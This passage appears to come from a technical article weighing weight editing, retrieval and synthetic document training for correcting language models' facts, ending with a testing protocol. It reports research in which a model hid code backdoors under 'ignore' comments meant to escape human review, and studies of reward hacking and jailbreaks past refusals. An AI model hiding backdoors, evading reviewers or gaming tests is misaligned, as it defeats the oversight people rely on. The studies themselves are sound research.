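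Whether weight editing or retrieval is cheaper depends on how many questions the assistant answers. If each weight edit costs $F$ and retrieval adds $c$ to the cost of each question, $m$ edits become cheaper than retrieval after about $mF/c$ questions, including those that no edit affects, because the system has to run a search for them too. A busy assistant with a few permanent corrections could reach that point quickly, but one with thousands of facts that change every month may never reach it, especially if it already retrieves documents for other reasons.

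Failed retrieval leaves a record that a failed weight edit does not. When retrieval misses an edit and the model gives its old answer, the system logs that it found nothing, so the company can look for questions that should have matched an entry.

If a company combines editing with retrieval, the edited weights could supply a fact that the search misses, but editing can also make a model worse at using what the search finds. Anand (2026), in *Sequential knowledge editing breaks a model's ability to tell good evidence from bad*, measured how strongly a model favoured its remembered answer over a different answer in an inserted passage, on facts unrelated to the edits. After 1,000 sequential edits to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with a cautious form of LoRA, the model's preference for memory or passage varied 36% less from fact to fact. Among the quarter of decisions where the model was most confident,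 the error rate rose from 21.7% to 34.2%. A company that checked only general accuracy would have missed these changes, because the model's score on MMLU, a broad exam, stayed the same.

### Changing a belief that affects conduct

Some of a model's factual errors matter mainly because of how they affect its actions. For example, an agent that manages files might wrongly treat a folder as backed up every night. After an edit, it might correctly answer "No" when asked whether the folder has a backup, but still plan a clean-up as if it could restore any file it deletes.

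*Modifying LLM Beliefs with Synthetic Document Finetuning* (Wang, Griffin and colleagues, 2025), by researchers at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, studies a method meant to carry a changed fact through to more of its consequences. The researchers count a model as believing a claim if the model consistently behaves in accordance with it. They start with a detailed description of a world where the claim is true and have a language model list the key facts. For each fact, the language model lists kinds of document that might mention it, such as news articles or textbooks, then writes and revises many examples. The researchers then fine-tune the target model on about 40,000 of these documents as if they were ordinary training text.

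The resulting models adopted most false claims but sometimes behaved inconsistently. Claude 3.5 Haiku, trained on documents saying that gravity follows an inverse cube law, used that law to solve a physics problem. But when the prompt described both the inverse cube law and the inverse square law and asked which was real, it chose the inverse square law.

In another experiment, the researchers instructed a model to hide backdoors in code and trained it on the false claim that human reviewers ignore any code below an "ignore" comment. It sometimes added such comments, even though it almost always identified the claim as false when it compared both versions. So a belief that a model rejects when asked can still affect its actions, just as a belief it states may not. (Putting the claim in the system prompt also worked here, so this test didn't require training.)

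### How deep an implanted belief goes

*Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) compared document training with prompting and AlphaEdit. The researchers gave 24 false claims to Llama 3.3 70B, one at a time. The claims ranged from plausible news to the inverse cube law. For prompting, the researchers had Claude write 20 persuasive system prompts for each claim and used the best one.

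They first tested whether the model used the false claim without being asked about it. For the claim that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F, the model had to write code for a smart oven, answer questions about safety in commercial bakeries, and estimate a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on how long ovens last at that temperature. The prompted and document-trained models usually reasoned from the false claims, except for the most implausible claims, while the models edited with AlphaEdit mostly didn't.

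The researchers then tested whether the models would give up the claim under pressure. They told each model that its training had included something false and that it should answer from first principles. They also had it criticize a text based on the claim, and had another model argue against the claim for four turns. The prompted models often gave up the claim, while the document-trained models usually kept it, again except for the most implausible claims. Making a document-trained Qwen3-32B reason for longer, up to about 1,200 tokens, also had little effect.

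Finally, they trained probes, simple classifiers that read a model's hidden states, to separate ordinary true statements from false ones. With both prompting and document training, the probes mostly classified the implanted claims as true. A stricter probe, trained to find implanted falsehoods, still detected most of them. It missed the document-trained claims about events after the model's training data ended, and three of the five about events shortly before that cutoff.

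Prompting therefore carries a fact through to its consequences but holds up poorly when someone disputes it. Some of that is appropriate, since all these claims were false and the model had reasons to reject them. But HalluEditBench found a similar weakness with true corrections. When a user repeatedly said the answer was wrong, models with the correction in their prompt often gave it up. After ROME and MEMIT edits, the rate at which Llama-3-8B and Mistral kept to the correction stayed almost the same over ten turns, although Llama-2 gave up corrections with every method. The test counted how often the model replied "Yes", so an edit that only made "Yes" more likely would also have scored well.

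The test put AlphaEdit at a disadvantage because Slocum and colleagues wanted to implant whole narratives and had to split each one into single-sentence edits. Short sentences lost the connections between facts, while longer ones added text before the subject, which also affected the key that AlphaEdit uses for the edit. Adding more versions of each sentence didn't help. The result shows that AlphaEdit is poor at implanting complicated beliefs, but it is weaker evidence about simple edits, such as changing one person's job title.

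A model's direct answer about a fact is weak evidence of how it will behave when it has to use that fact. One experiment shows this particularly clearly. It kept the number of documents at 40,000 but varied the number of different prompts used to generate them. More variety made little difference on direct questions but greatly improved results on the tests of tasks and consequences. Two models could therefore give similar answers about a fact but behave quite differently when they had to use it.

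Document training costs more than a weight edit. The belief usually began to appear after training on between 2,000 and 10,000 documents, and generating the full 40,000 cost about $80 per claim with Claude 3.5 Haiku or $16 with GPT-4.1 nano. The training can also make a model mention the implanted subject where it isn't relevant. Mixing in ordinary web text and starting each document with a special marker reduced these mentions but didn't eliminate them.

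### When the tests pass and the belief is still shallow

*Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) later found a case where even these tests were misleading. It studied reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score by exploiting a flaw in a test instead of doing the task. Models that learn to do this during training can start to behave badly in unrelated situations, but telling them in the training prompt that the hack is acceptable largely prevents this. Jose and Stastny tried to get the same protection by first training Llama-3.3-70B on about 56,000 documents that presented reward hacking as a useful way to find flaws.

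The model seemed to accept the idea. It approved of reward hacking when asked directly and in related tasks, and kept that view when challenged. The researchers then trained it on coding problems that it could pass by cheating. The documents made the resulting misalignment worse. The model's misalignment scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 across training runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for models that had learned to cheat without seeing the documents.

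In a second experiment, the documents linked reward hacking to consequentialism, the view that outcomes determine whether an act is right. The original model did not strongly associate the two. The model trained on these documents gave more consequentialist answers after it learned to cheat. Jose and Stastny conclude that document training can add a new association more easily than override an old one.

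The result comes from one model and one set of coding problems, and whether reward hacking is acceptable is partly a value judgement, so the result may not apply to ordinary facts. But it matches a pattern in weight editing, where an edited model can still use the old fact when answering other questions. It also means that a company that fine-tunes an edited model should test the edit again.

Training on documents can still improve a model's conduct. Anthropic reported in 2026 that training on documents consistent with Claude's constitution, its statement of how Claude should behave, along with example conversations and reinforcement learning, helped reduce misaligned behaviour in unfamiliar tests. Locate-then-edit methods have done less well in this role. *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard* (2026) describes an attempt to use editing to make a model judge work as an expert would. The edits produced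 small, useful shifts but often worked poorly when the expert's judgements were far from the model's own.

Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, tried to combine the convenience of a prompt with the deeper belief that comes from training on documents. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on documents about many different false facts, each preceded by its fact in a special tag. They then put a new fact in the tag and measured how often the model acted on it without mentioning the prompt. On simple questions, the rate rose from 9% for the original model to 65% after training on 100 facts and 86% after 10,000.

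The starting figure is low partly because the original model often followed the fact but said where it came from, which the scoring counted against it. In a product, naming the source would usually be an advantage. More relevant here, the trained model held to the fact under pressure better than a plainly prompted one, but less well than a model trained on documents about that fact alone. Some of prompting's weakness therefore seems to come from how models learn to treat their prompts, which further training can change.

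Teaching a deployed model something false also raises problems that an honest correction doesn't. Wang and colleagues warn that models may come to distrust what people tell them, even when it is true. They urge caution in using such training outside research, and recommend that anyone who uses it tell the model it has been trained this way, even without saying which facts were involved.

### Models whose weights are public

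A correction in the prompt works only when the model runs with that prompt. If a company publishes a model's weights, other people will run the model with their own instructions and without the company's store of edits. The company could publish the store too, but it couldn't make anyone use it. A correction that has to apply wherever the model runs must therefore be in the weights.

Whether an edit stays in place depends on what users want. Few people have a reason to remove a correction about who runs a company, but someone looking for dangerous information has a reason to undo an edit that hides it. Wang and colleagues taught Claude 3.5 Haiku false information about four dangerous topics, then used a long prompt to get past its refusals. The model almost always gave the false version. But a person who has the weights can also fine-tune them, and the researchers note that many methods of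 removing knowledge leave it recoverable with a little extra training. They propose a harder test, in which someone tries to train the model to tell the inserted beliefs from the true ones. Tools for reversing edits help an owner correct a mistake, but they could also help someone else remove a safeguard.

### When weight editing is the better choice

Weight editing has advantages. It needs no search or longer prompt, the edits remain in the weights when the model is published, and some edits hold up well when a user objects. Some methods collapse under sequential editing, but weight editing does not always damage the model. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) applied a version of MEMIT to LLaDA and Dream, two models that fill in masked words instead of writing from left to right. After editing, average scores on six general tests were within 0.5 percentage points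 of the original for LLaDA and 1.8 for Dream. These scores rule out a general breakdown, but Anand's results are a reason not to rely on such tests alone.

The table gives a reasonable first choice for each use. "Training on consequences" covers methods such as those of Gao and colleagues.

| Situation | First choice | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Many facts that change often | Retrieval from a store | Questions that don't mention the edited subject |
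| A few lasting facts behind many different questions | Training on consequences | Consequences missing from the training |
| A simple fact, mostly asked directly, with no time or memory for a search | Locate-then-edit | Questions where the edited fact comes second |
| A belief that affects conduct | Document training | Old associations that return in later training |
| Published weights | Any of the three methods that change weights | Users who fine-tune the model to undo the change |

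### Testing an edit before relying on it

No single score covers all these risks. The following protocol uses the failures above to decide what to check.

1. **List the consequences before editing.** Write down which answers should change, which should stay the same and which the new fact leaves open, since belief revision doesn't always have one right result. Include questions where the edited fact comes first, questions where it comes second, reversed questions, and questions that describe the subject without naming it. Someone who hasn't seen the training data should write them. Sutradhar and Roger, for example, rewarded a model for not mentioning its prompt, and warn that this made their own measure harder to trust.

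2. **Find the floor and the ceiling.** Score the unedited model on the new answers, with and without the new fact in its prompt, and also ask it for the other facts in each chain. The share of the possible improvement that the edit achieves is
$$G = \frac{S_{\text{edited}} - S_{\text{before}}}{S_{\text{prompt}} - S_{\text{before}}}$$
If the scores are 20% before the edit, 70% with the prompt and 45% after the edit, $G$ is 0.5. If the prompt barely helps, as on HalluEditBench, the model probably lacks other facts and $G$ tells you little about the edit.

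3. **Test the model as people will use it.** Let it write complete answers with its normal instructions, both with and without written reasoning. Count old answers, misplaced new objects and refusals separately, because they cause different amounts of harm.

4. **Give it work that depends on the fact.** For the file agent, set up a clean-up task in a safe copy of the system and check what it deletes. Don't mention backups in the request.

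5. **Argue with it.** Have a user dispute the correction for several turns, and put a document with the old fact in the prompt. If the model should change its mind when it sees good evidence, test that as well.

6. **Look for damage nearby.** Ask about the same subject's other facts and about other subjects with the same relation. Check whether the model brings up the new fact where it isn't relevant. If it also uses retrieved documents, test how well it judges them on facts that nobody edited.

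7. **For a store, test the search separately.** Record whether the system found every edit that a question needed, then whether the model used them. Otherwise a better model may hide a poor search, or the reverse.

8. **Ask enough questions.** If a model makes no errors on $n$ questions drawn at random from real use, the true error rate could still be as high as about $3/n$, with 95% confidence. Ten correct answers are therefore compatible with an error rate of more than 25%, and it takes about 300 to bring the limit down to 1%.

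9. **Repeat the tests after every later change.** This includes new edits, further fine-tuning and, for a store, a new retriever or base model. If the weights will be public, fine-tune a copy on unrelated data and then on data meant to restore the old answer, and see how much training it takes for the old answer to come back.
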